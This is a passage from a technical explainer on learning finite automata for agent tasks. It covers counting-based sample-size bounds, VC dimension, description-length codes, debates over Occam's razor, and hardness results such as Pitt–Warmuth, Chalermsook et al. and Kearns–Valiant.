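None of these figures includes the division by 3!. The office has eight kinds of mark, so knowing that they never overlap reduces the requirement from 28,539 traces to 1,146. With guards, the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of propositions, and doubling that number adds about 111 traces. The guarded automata can also read symbols in which several propositions are true at once.

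The restricted class may not contain an automaton for the task. If a state needs a third exit, or a guard has to test two propositions together, the learner may find no automaton consistent with the data. This failure is visible, because the theorem's guarantee applies only when an automaton in the class fits.

Symbolic automata are automata with conditions on their transitions. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) describes a learner that first builds an ordinary DFA over individual symbols and then generalises its transitions into conditions. The learner is guaranteed to find the target only if the sample includes a particular set of informative traces, which the counting bound doesn't require. According to the paper, nothing ensures in practice that the sample includes them.

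### Restricting the states as well

The number of states can also grow exponentially with the size of a task. *Automata Cascades* (Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a Minecraft-like world that has to build a bridge. The agent must first either get steel or collect wood, iron and fire in any order, and then use a factory. A single automaton has to remember which materials the agent has collected, and the number of combinations can double with each new material.

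Their alternative is a cascade, a chain of small automata in which each reads the input and the outputs of those before it. For the bridge, five automata with two states each are enough. Four record whether the agent has obtained wood, iron, fire or steel, one for each. The last switches on when the agent uses the factory with the right materials.

The saving comes from the narrow choice of rules for each component. For tasks of this shape with t steps, Ronca and colleagues count fewer than 2^(4t) possible input rules per component, and therefore fewer than 2^(4t²) cascades. For t = 10 this is at most 400 bits, and 5,638 traces are enough. A plain table with 2¹⁰ states over 11 symbols takes 113,664 bits and needs about 1.6 million traces. (The paper's own bounds have 1/ε² in place of 1/ε because they also cover targets outside the class, but the count is the same.)

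*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) gives a similar count for regular expressions, which are patterns such as "anything, then c, then anything, then o". There are only k^Θ(L) expressions with at most L symbols, where Θ(L) means a constant multiple of L, although the corresponding automata may have 2^Θ(L) states. The logarithm of the count, and therefore the sample size, grows with log k rather than k.

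### How much the counting loses

Without such restrictions, the growth with the alphabet is unavoidable in the worst case. The evidence is the VC dimension d of the class. In *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States* (1993), Ishigami and Tani showed that for a fixed k of at least 2, the DFAs with at most n states have

d = (k − 1 + o(1)) n log₂ n,

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. With a single symbol, d is only about n.

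The upper half of this result comes straight from counting, since d is at most log₂|H|. After the division by names, the logarithm of the count is

n + kn log₂ n − log₂((n − 1)!).

For large n, log₂((n − 1)!) is close to n log₂ n, so the leading term is (k − 1) n log₂ n. Dividing out the state names reduced the errand's sample size by only 36 traces, but for large automata it lowers the leading coefficient from k to k − 1.

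For the lower half, we need a set of traces that the automata can label in every way. With four states and four symbols, a small construction is enough. Let e move the automaton around its four states in a cycle, and let the first two states accept and the last two reject. Then consider the verdict in a state together with the verdict after one more e:

- The first state gives accept, accept.
- The second gives accept, reject.
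- The third gives reject, reject.
- The fourth gives reject, accept.

Every pair of verdicts therefore belongs to some state. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 traces that begin with zero to three e's, continue with c, o or d, and then either stop or have one more e. The 12 transitions on c, o and d are still free, and each decides the labels of two of these traces. By choosing where these transitions lead, we can give the 24 traces any labels. So the VC dimension d is at least 24, which equals (k − 1) n log₂ n. The count gives an upper limit of 33.

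Ishigami and Tani handle general n with a tree of states that reads the start of the trace. The tree's exits lead into a much smaller block of states, which stores strings of about log₂ n bits and reveals them one at a time as more symbols arrive.

The two halves agree in their leading term, so ln|H| is close to d ln 2 for large n, and counting behaviours gives almost as good a sample-size bound as using the VC dimension.

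### Lower and upper bounds together

For any learner, the worst trace distribution requires at least (d − 1)/(32ε) traces, the improved lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and others. For DFAs with many states the counting bound is approximately

(d ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

which is larger by a constant factor of a little over 20. For the errand the lower bound is still 88 traces, from the term that depends on δ, and dividing out the names has brought the upper bound down to 556. With ten propositions, the same construction around a four-state cycle gives d of at least 1,023 × 4 × 2 = 8,184. The 1989 lower bound that is proportional to d then requires at least 7,211 traces from any learner that has to handle all four-state tables.

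For VC classes in general, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives the standard bound for consistent learners as a constant times (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. The optimal bound has no log(1/ε) factor, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) reaches it, up to constants, with a specially designed learner. Learning DFAs doesn't require such a learner, because DFAs meet the condition of Li and colleagues that log|H| is at most a constant times d.

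Nondeterministic automata require a larger sample for the same number of states. They may have several next states for the same state and symbol, and they accept a trace if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. Each table entry is a set of states, with 2^n possibilities instead of n, so there are 2^(kn² + n) possible tables. Ishigami and Tani prove that d lies between (k − 1)n² and kn² for large n. A nondeterministic version of the errand's class has 2⁶⁸ tables and needs 1,035 traces.

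Nondeterministic automata can make up for this by having fewer states. Domaratzki and colleagues construct at least 2^(n−2) languages that a nondeterministic automaton can accept with n states but a deterministic one needs 2^n states to accept. For n = 10 and an alphabet of four symbols, the nondeterministic automaton takes 410 bits and the deterministic one takes 41,984.

### Trace length

None of these formulas contains the length of a trace. Each trace has one label, and a faulty automaton gets the label of a randomly drawn trace right with probability below 1 − ε, however long the traces are. Length affects the result only through the trace distribution, which determines how long the traces are and how often an automaton mislabels them. Even if the machine predicts a reward at every step, the whole trace counts as a single test, because steps within an episode are not independent.

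Limiting the length of traces doesn't remove the difficulty either. The 24 traces that four-state automata can label in every way have at most five symbols each. For nondeterministic automata with two symbols, *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length* (Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound of about n²/4 on the VC dimension, even when all traces have the same, suitably chosen length.

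Some related bounds do depend on trace length. The sample bound for the learner in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* includes a factor that grows with trace length, but more slowly than any positive power of it. That factor comes from how the learner works, not from the number of machines. Ronca and colleagues find a logarithmic dependence on length when the class is infinite, for example when a neural network turns each video frame into a symbol before the automaton reads it. Their proof has to bound the number of ways such networks can classify the individual frames, and m traces of up to M frames each contain up to mM frames in total.

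## Choosing the measure of size before seeing the data

An automaton with an error above 5% has at most about a one in 7 trillion chance of fitting 592 independent traces. The coffee errand has 69 billion four-state tables. Even if all of them were faulty, their chances of fitting by luck would add up to just under 1%. Limiting the number of states helps only because it limits the number of tables. Any other limit on that number works equally well if the user sets it before the traces arrive.

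In the weighted bound, each automaton's error bound depends on the length of its codeword. The user may assign codewords in any way, as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. Measuring size by the number of states amounts to choosing a code in which automata with few states have short codewords.

### A one-bit codeword for 200 states

Suppose the errand has a deadline, so that a delivery counts only within the first 100 symbols. An automaton for this task must track both the number of symbols read and whether the agent has coffee. It needs 200 states in total: 99 without coffee, 99 with coffee, a "done" state and a "failed" state.

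Encoding this automaton as its number of states followed by its table takes 6,800 bits. With 592 traces and δ = 0.01, the formula gives an error bound of 797%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A bound of 5% would require about 94,000 traces.

Suppose the designer suspects a deadline and changes the code before collecting any traces. The deadline automaton gets the codeword 0, and every other automaton gets a 1 followed by its old codeword. If the deadline automaton fits all 592 traces, its error bound is (ln 2 + ln 100)/592, or 0.9%.

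| Automaton that fits 592 traces | Bits, old code | Error bound | Bits, new code | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-state automaton | 12 | 2.2% | 13 | 2.3% |
| Any four-state automaton | 40 | 5.5% | 41 | 5.6% |
| The deadline automaton | 6,800 | none | 1 | 0.9% |
| Any other 200-state automaton | 6,800 | none | 6,801 | none |

Even without the bits that encode the number of states, the bound for an arbitrary four-state automaton is still 5.0%. The deadline automaton has fifty times as many states, but its bound is much tighter because the designer singled it out before seeing the data.

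A 200-state table filled in at random would get the same 0.9% bound if it had the one-bit codeword and then fitted every trace. It almost certainly wouldn't fit, whereas the deadline automaton might, because the designer had a reason for choosing it. That reason affects the chance of finding a consistent automaton, but it doesn't appear in the bound.

The bounds also hold for all automata at once. On traces of up to 100 symbols, the deadline automaton and the four-state automaton give the same labels. If the agent's episodes never run longer than that, the two have the same error, and the 0.9% bound applies to both. The 5.6% bound for the four-state automaton is still correct, but looser than necessary.

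Favouring one automaton only slightly weakens the bounds for the others. Their codewords grow by one bit, which adds 0.12 percentage points to their bounds at 592 traces, or about 14 traces to the number needed for a 5% bound. But at most two automata can have one-bit codewords, and if two do, no codewords are left for the rest. A designer with eight likely automata in mind could give each a four-bit codeword, with a bound of 1.2%, and still keep half of the permitted failure probability δ for all the remaining automata.

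### Naming the automaton afterwards

Suppose instead that the learner stores 592 traces in a lookup table, and the user then chooses a code in which this table has the codeword 0. The formula again gives 0.9%, but the true error can be close to 30%, as with the earlier table for the errand.

The proof fails at its first step, which bounds the chance that a table fits the traces by luck. A table chosen in advance, with an error of 0.30, would fit 592 independent traces with probability 0.7⁵⁹², or about 10⁻⁹². A table built from those traces is certain to fit them, so the bound doesn't apply to it, however short its name is.

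The code also fails, because the user's policy would give a one-bit codeword and half of δ to every table that some sample could have produced. With only three such tables, the shares add up to 1.5δ.

A valid code must assign a codeword to every table the learner might build. If all traces are 20 symbols long, each takes 40 bits to write down. A table that answers "failure" by default only needs to list the successes. If 30 in every 100 traces are successes, the table grows by about 12 bits per trace collected. The error bound then stays at around 12 ln 2, or 830%, however many traces the user collects.

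In 1994, the philosophers of science Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised the "subfamily problem", which involves a similar trick. After seeing the data, anyone can pick a complicated curve that passes through every point and declare a family containing only that curve. A method that balances fit against the size of the family would choose this one, because it fits perfectly and is as small as possible. Sterkenburg replies in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the guarantees are probabilities calculated before sampling, for families already chosen. Before the data arrived, nothing made it likely that this particular curve would fit.

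Milder versions are easier to commit by accident. A user might measure the same automaton by states, by transitions and by the length of a regular expression, then report whichever gives the best bound. The user can avoid this by fixing all the candidate codes before seeing the data. With ten codes, the user can describe each automaton by its shortest codeword plus log₂ 10 bits to identify the code. At ε = 0.05, these extra bits add only 46 traces to the required sample.

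### Does the theorem favour simple hypotheses?

The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* presents the theorem as a formal justification of Occam's principle, though in a restricted setting. Daniel Herrmann disputes this in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the source of the "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex hypotheses.

Herrmann's argument has two premises. The first is that only the number of hypotheses matters, which the proof supports. The second is that the learner must also be sure of returning an approximately correct hypothesis. This requires the hypothesis spaces to have a certain "similarity property", meaning that the restricted class has to contain something close enough to the target to fit the sample. He thinks the result depends mostly on this unstated assumption.

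The proof requires only that the returned automaton fit the data, so it doesn't use the second premise. Similarity is needed to get an automaton at all, but the error bound on that automaton holds without it.

Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) that an Occam algorithm doesn't need similarity even to get an answer. Its output limit is never below the length of the target, so the target is always among the candidates. There are few short descriptions, so a class can include all of them and still be small. An "Anti-Occam" learner could also guarantee that the target is included by searching every hypothesis above some minimum length, but there are far too many of those. For task automata, the class of all 200-state tables over four symbols needs about 88,000 traces at ε = 0.05, compared with 592 for four-state tables.

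This seems to be the strongest part of the reply. Their claim that Anti-Occam algorithms are ill-defined without an upper limit on length is weaker for automata, because once the user sets a limit of 200 states, there are longest descriptions, and a learner could search only those. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010, updated 2025), Cosma Shalizi also doubts that the charge is fair. He considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined but dependent on how the hypotheses are represented, and points out that the original Occam algorithms depend on this too.

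Shalizi argues that the guarantee comes entirely from how few rules are considered. He numbers all possible classification rules in some order and considers only those with serial number p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of traces. With 592 traces there are 107 such primes. A rule from this list that fits every trace has an error bound of 1.6%, well below the 5% for an arbitrary four-state automaton. Yet most of the rules are enormously long. The serial number already takes 7,257 bits to write out for p = 5, and about 2.3 million for p = 7.

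The calculation is correct, but it doesn't contradict the theorem about short descriptions. A list of 107 rules is itself a code that gives each rule a seven-bit codeword. The proof uses this code, in which Shalizi's programs are short even though they are long in the original numbering. Any hypothesis can therefore be short in the theorem's sense if someone puts it on a short list before seeing the data.

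Keinath-Esmail and Louis construct almost the same example, using a special kind of prime, but draw a different lesson from it. Their learner works because somebody already knows that the target is on the peculiar list. Without that knowledge, there is no reason to expect any rule on the list to fit. This is compatible with Shalizi's example, which concerns the bound for a rule that fits, not the chance of finding one.

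They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target. This is consistent with the Occam bound, as a calculation for the errand shows. If coin tosses decided the labels of 592 different traces, the chance that any of the 2³⁶ four-state tables fitted them would be at most 2⁻⁵⁵⁶, so the guarantee would almost never apply. If a four-state automaton does fit, this is strong evidence that the labels have some structure, though not that the true task has four states.

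*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) gives the most developed defence of simplicity. Sterkenburg concedes that description length is a poor measure of the simplicity of a single hypothesis, because any hypothesis that is simple in one language is complex in another. He instead measures the simplicity of a class of hypotheses by its VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes them. By this measure, the class containing only the 200-state deadline automaton is simpler than the class of four-state tables, because its VC dimension is 0 and theirs is at least 24.

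Sterkenburg then argues that a user who wants a stronger guarantee should choose a class with a lower VC dimension, as far as prior knowledge allows. This assumes that the traces are drawn independently from one distribution and that a guarantee calculated before sampling counts as a justification. The second assumption is open to dispute, because such a guarantee describes the reliability of the procedure and doesn't give the probability that the automaton it returns is good. The argument also doesn't identify the right class, since a class with one member has the best possible guarantee but is useless if that member is wrong.

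In the 2025 sequel, Sterkenburg responds to a worry associated with the philosopher John Norton, that a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for background facts about the domain. Sterkenburg argues that the preference can be sensible even for someone who doubts those facts, because a wrong guess does little harm and a right one helps a lot. In one of his examples, with a hundred nested classes, the error term for the 25th class is about half what it would be without the ordering. The deadline automaton is a more extreme case, since a wrong guess adds 14 traces to the number required, while a right one makes 592 traces enough where the old code would have required tens of thousands.

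All five authors accept the theorem and agree that it doesn't show simple hypotheses to be more likely to be true. Judea Pearl had already written in 1978, in a paper that the 1987 work built on, that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". The five also agree that the size of the class matters and that its members can be as complicated as anyone likes. They disagree about whether the benefit of searching a small class should be called Occam's razor. Herrmann and Shalizi think it shouldn't, Keinath-Esmail and Louis call it pragmatic, and Sterkenburg considers it a genuine rule of method.

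The name makes no difference to the number of traces needed to learn a task automaton. Counting states is a reasonable default if designers usually build tasks from a few stages, which is the kind of background fact Norton has in mind. Counting states works badly for tasks with deadlines or quantities, where a task described in one short sentence can need hundreds of states. A designer who expects such tasks can give them short codewords without having to prove that the expectation is right.

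### What to write down first

Before collecting traces, the user should write down the size measure, the alphabet and the largest number of states the learner will consider. Otherwise, the user could end up adjusting any of these to fit the data.

The choice of alphabet is the easiest to overlook. Suppose no small automaton fits the errand's traces, and the user notices that the failures involve mail and adds a symbol for it. The office has eight kinds of mark, so the user has in effect used the data to choose among 2⁸ = 256 alphabets. Adding eight bits to every codeword accounts for this choice and requires 111 more traces at ε = 0.05, provided the user listed the eight marks in advance. The extra bits don't cover an event that nobody thought of until the traces suggested it, because it has no codeword.

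The largest number of states matters because δ is divided among the sizes. If the limit is 20 states and every size gets an equal share, each size needs 60 extra traces, which raises the four-state figure from 592 to 652. If no automaton with up to 20 states fits the traces, no part of δ is left for one with 21. A user who can't name a limit can instead write down shares that shrink as the number of states n grows, such as δ/(n(n + 1)).

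A user can still look at data while designing the code. For example, they can record 50 pilot episodes, notice a deadline, and give the deadline automaton its one-bit codeword, as long as those 50 don't count towards the 592. An automaton that was named too late can also be tested on fresh traces. For the errand, it would be enough to record "symbols c, o, d and e; size measured in states; at most 20 states, with equal shares of δ; ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01", dated before the first trace that counts.

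## Why small consistent automata are hard to find

A computer can search for a four-state automaton consistent with the coffee errand's 592 traces by trying all 69 billion tables, which takes just over a minute at a billion tables a second. With ten states and the same four symbols, the counting bound rises to about 2,070 traces, three and a half times as many. But the number of tables rises to about 10⁴³, and the same computer would need about 3 × 10²⁶ years to try them all.

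The sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of automata, while the time for an exhaustive search grows with the number itself. A cleverer method might not have to try every table, so this comparison doesn't prove that the problem is hard. The evidence for that comes from complexity theory. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps at most polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether some automaton with at most n states fits the sample is in NP, because an algorithm can check a proposed automaton by running it on the traces. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time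 algorithm.

### Complete and incomplete samples

Gold proved in 1978 that finding a smallest consistent DFA is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993), report Dana Angluin's result that even deciding whether a two-state DFA fits the data is NP-hard. Since the number of states is fixed at two, the difficulty must come from the size of the alphabet. An alphabet of k symbols allows 2^(2k+2) two-state tables, which is only 1,024 for the errand's four symbols but more than 10¹⁵⁴ for the office's 256 possible inputs.

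Standard algorithms minimise a given automaton in polynomial time, but finding a small automaton consistent with a sample is a different problem. Among the errand's first three traces, only e c e e o is a success. A lookup table that accepts this trace and nothing else fits the sample, and minimising it leaves seven states, the fewest possible for a DFA that accepts exactly this trace. But a two-state automaton also fits the sample. The sample leaves almost all traces unlabelled, and a learner gets a smaller automaton by choosing the missing labels well.

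The problem becomes easy if no labels are missing. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin gave a polynomial-time algorithm for samples that contain every trace up to some length. One method for such samples goes through the possible beginnings of a trace from shortest to longest and turns some of them into states. To compare a new beginning with an existing state, it adds the same continuation to both and looks up the two labels. The beginning becomes a new state if, for each existing state, some continuation gives different labels. Otherwise the method merges it with a state that it matches. Any two of the resulting states differ on some recorded continuation, so no consistent automaton can have fewer states.

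For the errand, the 341 traces of at most four symbols leave only one choice at every step, and the method recovers the four-state table exactly. But the size of a complete sample grows quickly with trace length. There are 1.4 million traces of at most ten symbols, and an agent would have to produce all of them, including any that its environment makes impossible. Angluin proved that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the strings up to the given length is missing.

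### Settling for a larger automaton

The Occam theorem doesn't require the smallest automaton. If a fast learner returned an automaton with eight states for the errand instead of four, the user would need 1,449 traces instead of 616. With 16 states, the square of the minimum, the user would need about 3,400 traces, and with 64 states, the cube, about 18,400. A simulator could produce any of these samples. So a fast algorithm would be good enough for learning if the number of states it returned always stayed below some fixed power of the minimum.

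Ming Li and Umesh Vazirani proved the first result against this hope in the late 1980s. They showed that it is NP-hard to find a consistent automaton within a factor of 9/8 of the minimum size. This doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always stays within a factor of two.

Let opt be the number of states in the smallest DFA that fits the sample. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a consistent automaton with fewer than opt^r states, whatever the constant r. This is true even with an alphabet of two symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton, a regular expression or a regular grammar.

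### Counters that encode a puzzle

The proof uses an NP-hard problem called 1-in-3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables. A solution sets the variables so that exactly one variable in each clause is true.

For r = 2, Pitt and Warmuth choose an odd number p and translate the puzzle into a sample of labelled words. If the puzzle has a solution, a DFA with p states fits the sample. If it has none, no DFA or NFA with fewer than p² states fits. An algorithm that always found a fitting automaton with fewer than opt² states could therefore be used to decide whether the puzzle has a solution, by checking whether the automaton it returns has fewer than p² states.

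The p-state DFA is a counter. Its states form a ring, and the starting state is the only accepting one. The alphabet has one letter for each variable, plus an extra letter t. The counter moves one state along the ring when it reads t or the letter of a true variable, and stays put when it reads the letter of a false variable. Each way of setting the variables therefore gives a different counter, which accepts a word if the number of moves is a multiple of p.

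Suppose p = 3 and the puzzle has a single clause with the variables x, y and z. Let q be the word xxxyyyzzzt. Three copies of a letter move the counter either once around the ring or not at all, so q always moves it a net one state forward. Let X be xyyyzzzt, the same word with only one x. Ignoring full turns, X moves the counter two states forward if x is true and one if x is false. Define Y and Z in the same way. The sample includes XYZ and XYqq as words to reject. The table shows how far each word moves the counter, again ignoring full turns within X, Y, Z and q.

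| True variables | XYZ | XYqq |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3, accepted | 4, rejected |
| x | 4, rejected | 5, rejected |
| x and y | 5, rejected | 6, accepted |
| x, y and z | 6, accepted | 6, accepted |

The sample also includes XZqq and YZqq, which exclude the other two pairs. A counter rejects all four words only if exactly one of the three variables is true, as the clause requires.

The proof must still show that every consistent automaton is large if the puzzle has no solution. The sample contains one word that the automaton must accept, q repeated p² times. An automaton with fewer than p² states must revisit a state while reading this word, so it contains a loop. Because the sample labels q^a as rejected whenever a is not a multiple of p, the loop has at least p states at which a copy of q can end.

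Each variable has p − 1 words that contain between 1 and p − 1 copies of its letter instead of p. If such a word leads from one of these loop states to another, other rejected words in the sample force the automaton to treat that variable consistently as true or as false. If this happened for every variable, the automaton would give a solution to the puzzle. So if the puzzle has no solution, some variable's p − 1 words never lead back to these loop states. Pitt and Warmuth show that those words then lead to p − 1 new states for each of the p or more loop states, so the automaton has at least p + p(p − 1) = p² states.

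A more elaborate version of the construction increases the gap from p versus p² to p versus p^r. Writing each letter as a string of bits then reduces the alphabet to two symbols.

### Why this doesn't exclude PAC learning

Pitt and Warmuth wanted to know whether a fast algorithm can learn DFAs, but they point out that their theorem doesn't answer this. Producing small consistent automata is enough for PAC learning, but their paper doesn't show that it is necessary.

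The theorem's limit, opt^r, depends only on the smallest automaton, but an Occam algorithm's output may also grow with the sample, as long as the power of m is below 1. In the proof, the total length N of a sample for v variables can reach about p¹⁴v⁴ symbols, while the gap between p and p² is only a factor of p. The paper therefore excludes outputs of opt · N^β states only for β below 1/14.

The learner might also return something other than an automaton. Counters are easy to predict, because whether a counter accepts a word depends only on how often each letter occurs. If a counter accepts two words, it also accepts any word whose letter counts are the sum or difference of theirs. A learner can store the letter counts of the accepted words and accept a new word exactly when its counts result from adding and subtracting the stored ones. This rule fits every sample labelled by a counter and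 never accepts a word that the counter rejects. Pitt and Warmuth's problem is hard because it requires expressing such a rule as a small automaton.

### Turning a learner into an Occam algorithm

Board and Pitt (1992), in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, the full version of their 1990 converse, showed that for many classes a PAC learner provides small consistent hypotheses. Their method relies on the fact that a PAC learner has to work for every trace distribution, including the uniform distribution over the m traces in the sample. Under this distribution, an automaton's error is the fraction of the sample that it mislabels. So we can run the learner on random draws from the sample, list the few traces that its automaton mislabels, and correct them one by one.

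The corrected hypothesis must also be an automaton, and it can't be too large. A class is closed under exception lists if a polynomial-time algorithm can take any hypothesis in the class and a finite list of cases, and return a hypothesis in the class that differs from the original on exactly those cases. DFAs over a fixed alphabet have this property. The new automaton starts with a tree containing every prefix of every exceptional trace. At the end of each exceptional trace, the original verdict is reversed. A trace that leaves the tree continues in the original automaton, from the state it would have reached there. This adds at most as many states as the total length of the exceptions, plus one.

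For example, the two-state automaton that waits for the first o wrongly accepts the traces o and d c o. These have five distinct beginnings, counting the empty one, so listing them as exceptions gives an automaton with seven states. It rejects both traces but still accepts e o, where the agent also arrives without coffee. An exception list makes an automaton consistent with the sample without improving it on other traces.

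The accuracy ε asked of the learner determines how large the result is. The learner's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, and it can't write down an automaton larger than its running time allows. For a fixed target, its output therefore grows no faster than (1/ε)^a for some constant a. The construction, which Keinath-Esmail sets out in detail, uses

ε = m^(−1/(a+1)).

The size of the learner's automaton then grows at most like m^(a/(a+1)), and there are at most εm = m^(a/(a+1)) exceptions. Because the exponent a/(a+1) is below 1, the whole procedure is an Occam algorithm. For a = 3 and 10,000 traces, ε is 0.1 and there are at most 1,000 exceptions. A smaller ε would allow fewer exceptions but might require a larger automaton.

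Board and Pitt's learner, however, received the target's size and δ as inputs, and the limit on its output size included a polynomial in 1/δ. The original definition of an Occam algorithm has neither these inputs nor the dependence on 1/δ. Keinath-Esmail's repair derives both inputs from the sample. It runs the learner with size limit y and failure probability 1/y, choosing y so that the running time is at most m steps but would exceed m if y were doubled. If the sample is large enough, y is at least as large as both the target's size and 1/δ.

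The proof then treats y as polynomially related to the target's size. This step looks doubtful for samples much larger than the target requires, because y grows with m. A simpler way to remove δ is to count the learner's mistakes on the sample. We run the learner with a failure probability of 1/2 and repeat whenever it makes more than εm mistakes. With up to seven runs, the chance of failure is below 1%, and the size limit for each run stays the same however small the final δ is.

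### Almost no better than a lookup table

The converse implies that if small consistent DFAs are hard to find, then DFAs are hard to learn. This argument needs a hardness result that covers outputs whose size grows as any power of m below 1, but Pitt and Warmuth's result covered only powers up to 1/14. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) extended the result to every power below 1, 25 years after Pitt and Warmuth raised the question.

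For a sample of N bits and any constant γ > 0, they proved that it is NP-hard to tell apart two cases:

- Some DFA with N^γ states fits the sample.
- Every DFA that fits the sample has at least N^(1−γ) states.

For N = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.1, these are about 4 and 250,000 states. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with N, not how hard any particular sample is. A lookup table needs at most about N states, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee an automaton much smaller than one that stores the sample.

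The proof starts from graph colouring, which gives each vertex a colour so that no two adjacent vertices share one. For a graph with V vertices, it is NP-hard to tell whether V^γ colours are enough or at least V^(1−γ) are necessary. The simplest version of the construction gives each vertex a binary name. For each vertex, the sample has a success consisting of its name, a 1, and its name backwards. For each pair of adjacent vertices u and v, the sample has a failure consisting of the name of u, a 1, and the name of v backwards.

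Suppose a consistent DFA reached the same state after reading the names of two adjacent vertices u and v. If both traces then continued with a 1 and the name of v backwards, they would get the same verdict, but the sample labels one a success and the other a failure. So adjacent vertices lead to different states, and using the states as colours gives a valid colouring. The DFA therefore has at least as many states as the graph needs colours.

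The converse doesn't hold, because a graph with few colours may still require a large automaton, partly to read the vertices' names. Chalermsook and colleagues get around this by multiplying the graph with itself before building the sample. The vertices of the new graph are lists of ℓ vertices from the old one. Two lists are adjacent if, at the first position where they differ, their entries are adjacent in the old graph. The number of colours needed is then roughly the old number to the power ℓ, while the number of states needed to read one entry stays the same.

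With a more compact encoding for these product graphs, the sample has about V^(ℓ+2) bits. If the original graph needs χ colours, the smallest consistent DFA has between roughly χ^ℓ and χ^(2ℓ) · V⁴ states. For ℓ = 100, a graph that needs V^0.01 colours gives at most about V⁶ states, and one that needs V^0.99 colours gives at least about V⁹⁹. The sample size N is about V¹⁰² bits, so these bounds are about N^0.06 and N^0.97. A larger ℓ and a smaller γ for the colouring problem bring the exponents as close to 0 and 1 as we like.

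Now suppose a fast PAC learner for DFAs existed that always returned a DFA. By Board and Pitt's theorem, there would also be an Occam algorithm for DFAs. Suppose its output has at most n² · L² · m^0.9 states, where n is the size of the smallest consistent DFA and L is the length of the longest trace. The traces in the hard samples are only about log N bits long, and there are at most N of them. If a DFA with N^0.02 states fits, the algorithm returns at most about

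N^0.04 · (log N)² · N^0.9

states, which is less than N^0.98 for large N. If every consistent DFA has at least N^0.98 states, it can't return one that small. The size of its output would therefore distinguish the two cases. The same argument works for any other constants in the Occam condition, with a suitable γ.

The learner uses random examples and sometimes fails, so the contradiction is with NP ≠ RP instead of P ≠ NP. RP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever giving a false "yes", and with at most a 50% chance of missing a true one. Here a false "yes" is impossible because the algorithm answers "yes" only when it has found a small consistent automaton. Therefore, unless NP = RP, DFAs are not properly PAC learnable in polynomial time. "Properly" means that the learner must return a hypothesis from the same class as the target, in this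 case a DFA.

For nondeterministic automata, the method gives N^(1/2−γ) in place of N^(1−γ). This rules out Occam algorithms only when the power of m is below one half, so it doesn't rule out proper learning of nondeterministic automata.

### Hypotheses of any kind

The restriction to proper learning can make a large difference. Consider rules of the form "one of these two conjunctions is true", such as (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). Learning such a rule is NP-hard if the learner has to return a rule of the same form. But this rule is equivalent to

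(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄).

A learner that may return a list of two-variable conditions can treat each possible condition as a new variable and learn an ordinary conjunction in polynomial time. A different kind of hypothesis might make DFAs easy to learn too.

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), showed that a fast learner for DFAs is unlikely to exist, even if it may output any hypothesis that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time and only has to do slightly better than guessing. Such a learner could break RSA, a widely used encryption method, and factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If either problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no such learner exists.

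The argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In RSA, the recipient publishes two numbers, say 33 and 3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The recipient knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can use this to work out a secret exponent, here 7. Raising 31 to the 7th power and taking the remainder gives back 4. An eavesdropper can't work out the exponent with realistic numbers, but she can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes. Each encrypted message, paired with its original, is a labelled example of decryption. If she could learn to decrypt from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

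Kearns and Valiant use the last bit of the message as the label. Predicting this bit even slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. They also do part of the decryption in advance by including repeated squares of the encrypted message in each example. Here these are 31, 31² (remainder 4) and 31⁴ (remainder 16). Multiplying the three gives 31⁷, which also has remainder 4. A small Boolean formula can do the remaining calculation, and the paper extends the result to acyclic DFAs.

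In these problems a small automaton exists and the Occam theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, but no fast algorithm can learn from them unless the encryption is breakable. Replacing the automaton with a neural network or any other efficient program doesn't help in the worst case.

The wider result requires a stronger assumption. If NP = RP, then RSA is breakable, but nobody has shown the converse. Chalermsook and colleagues cite Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, who showed that many standard kinds of reduction can't derive the hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This suggests that the stronger assumption will be hard to avoid.

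### Worst-case results

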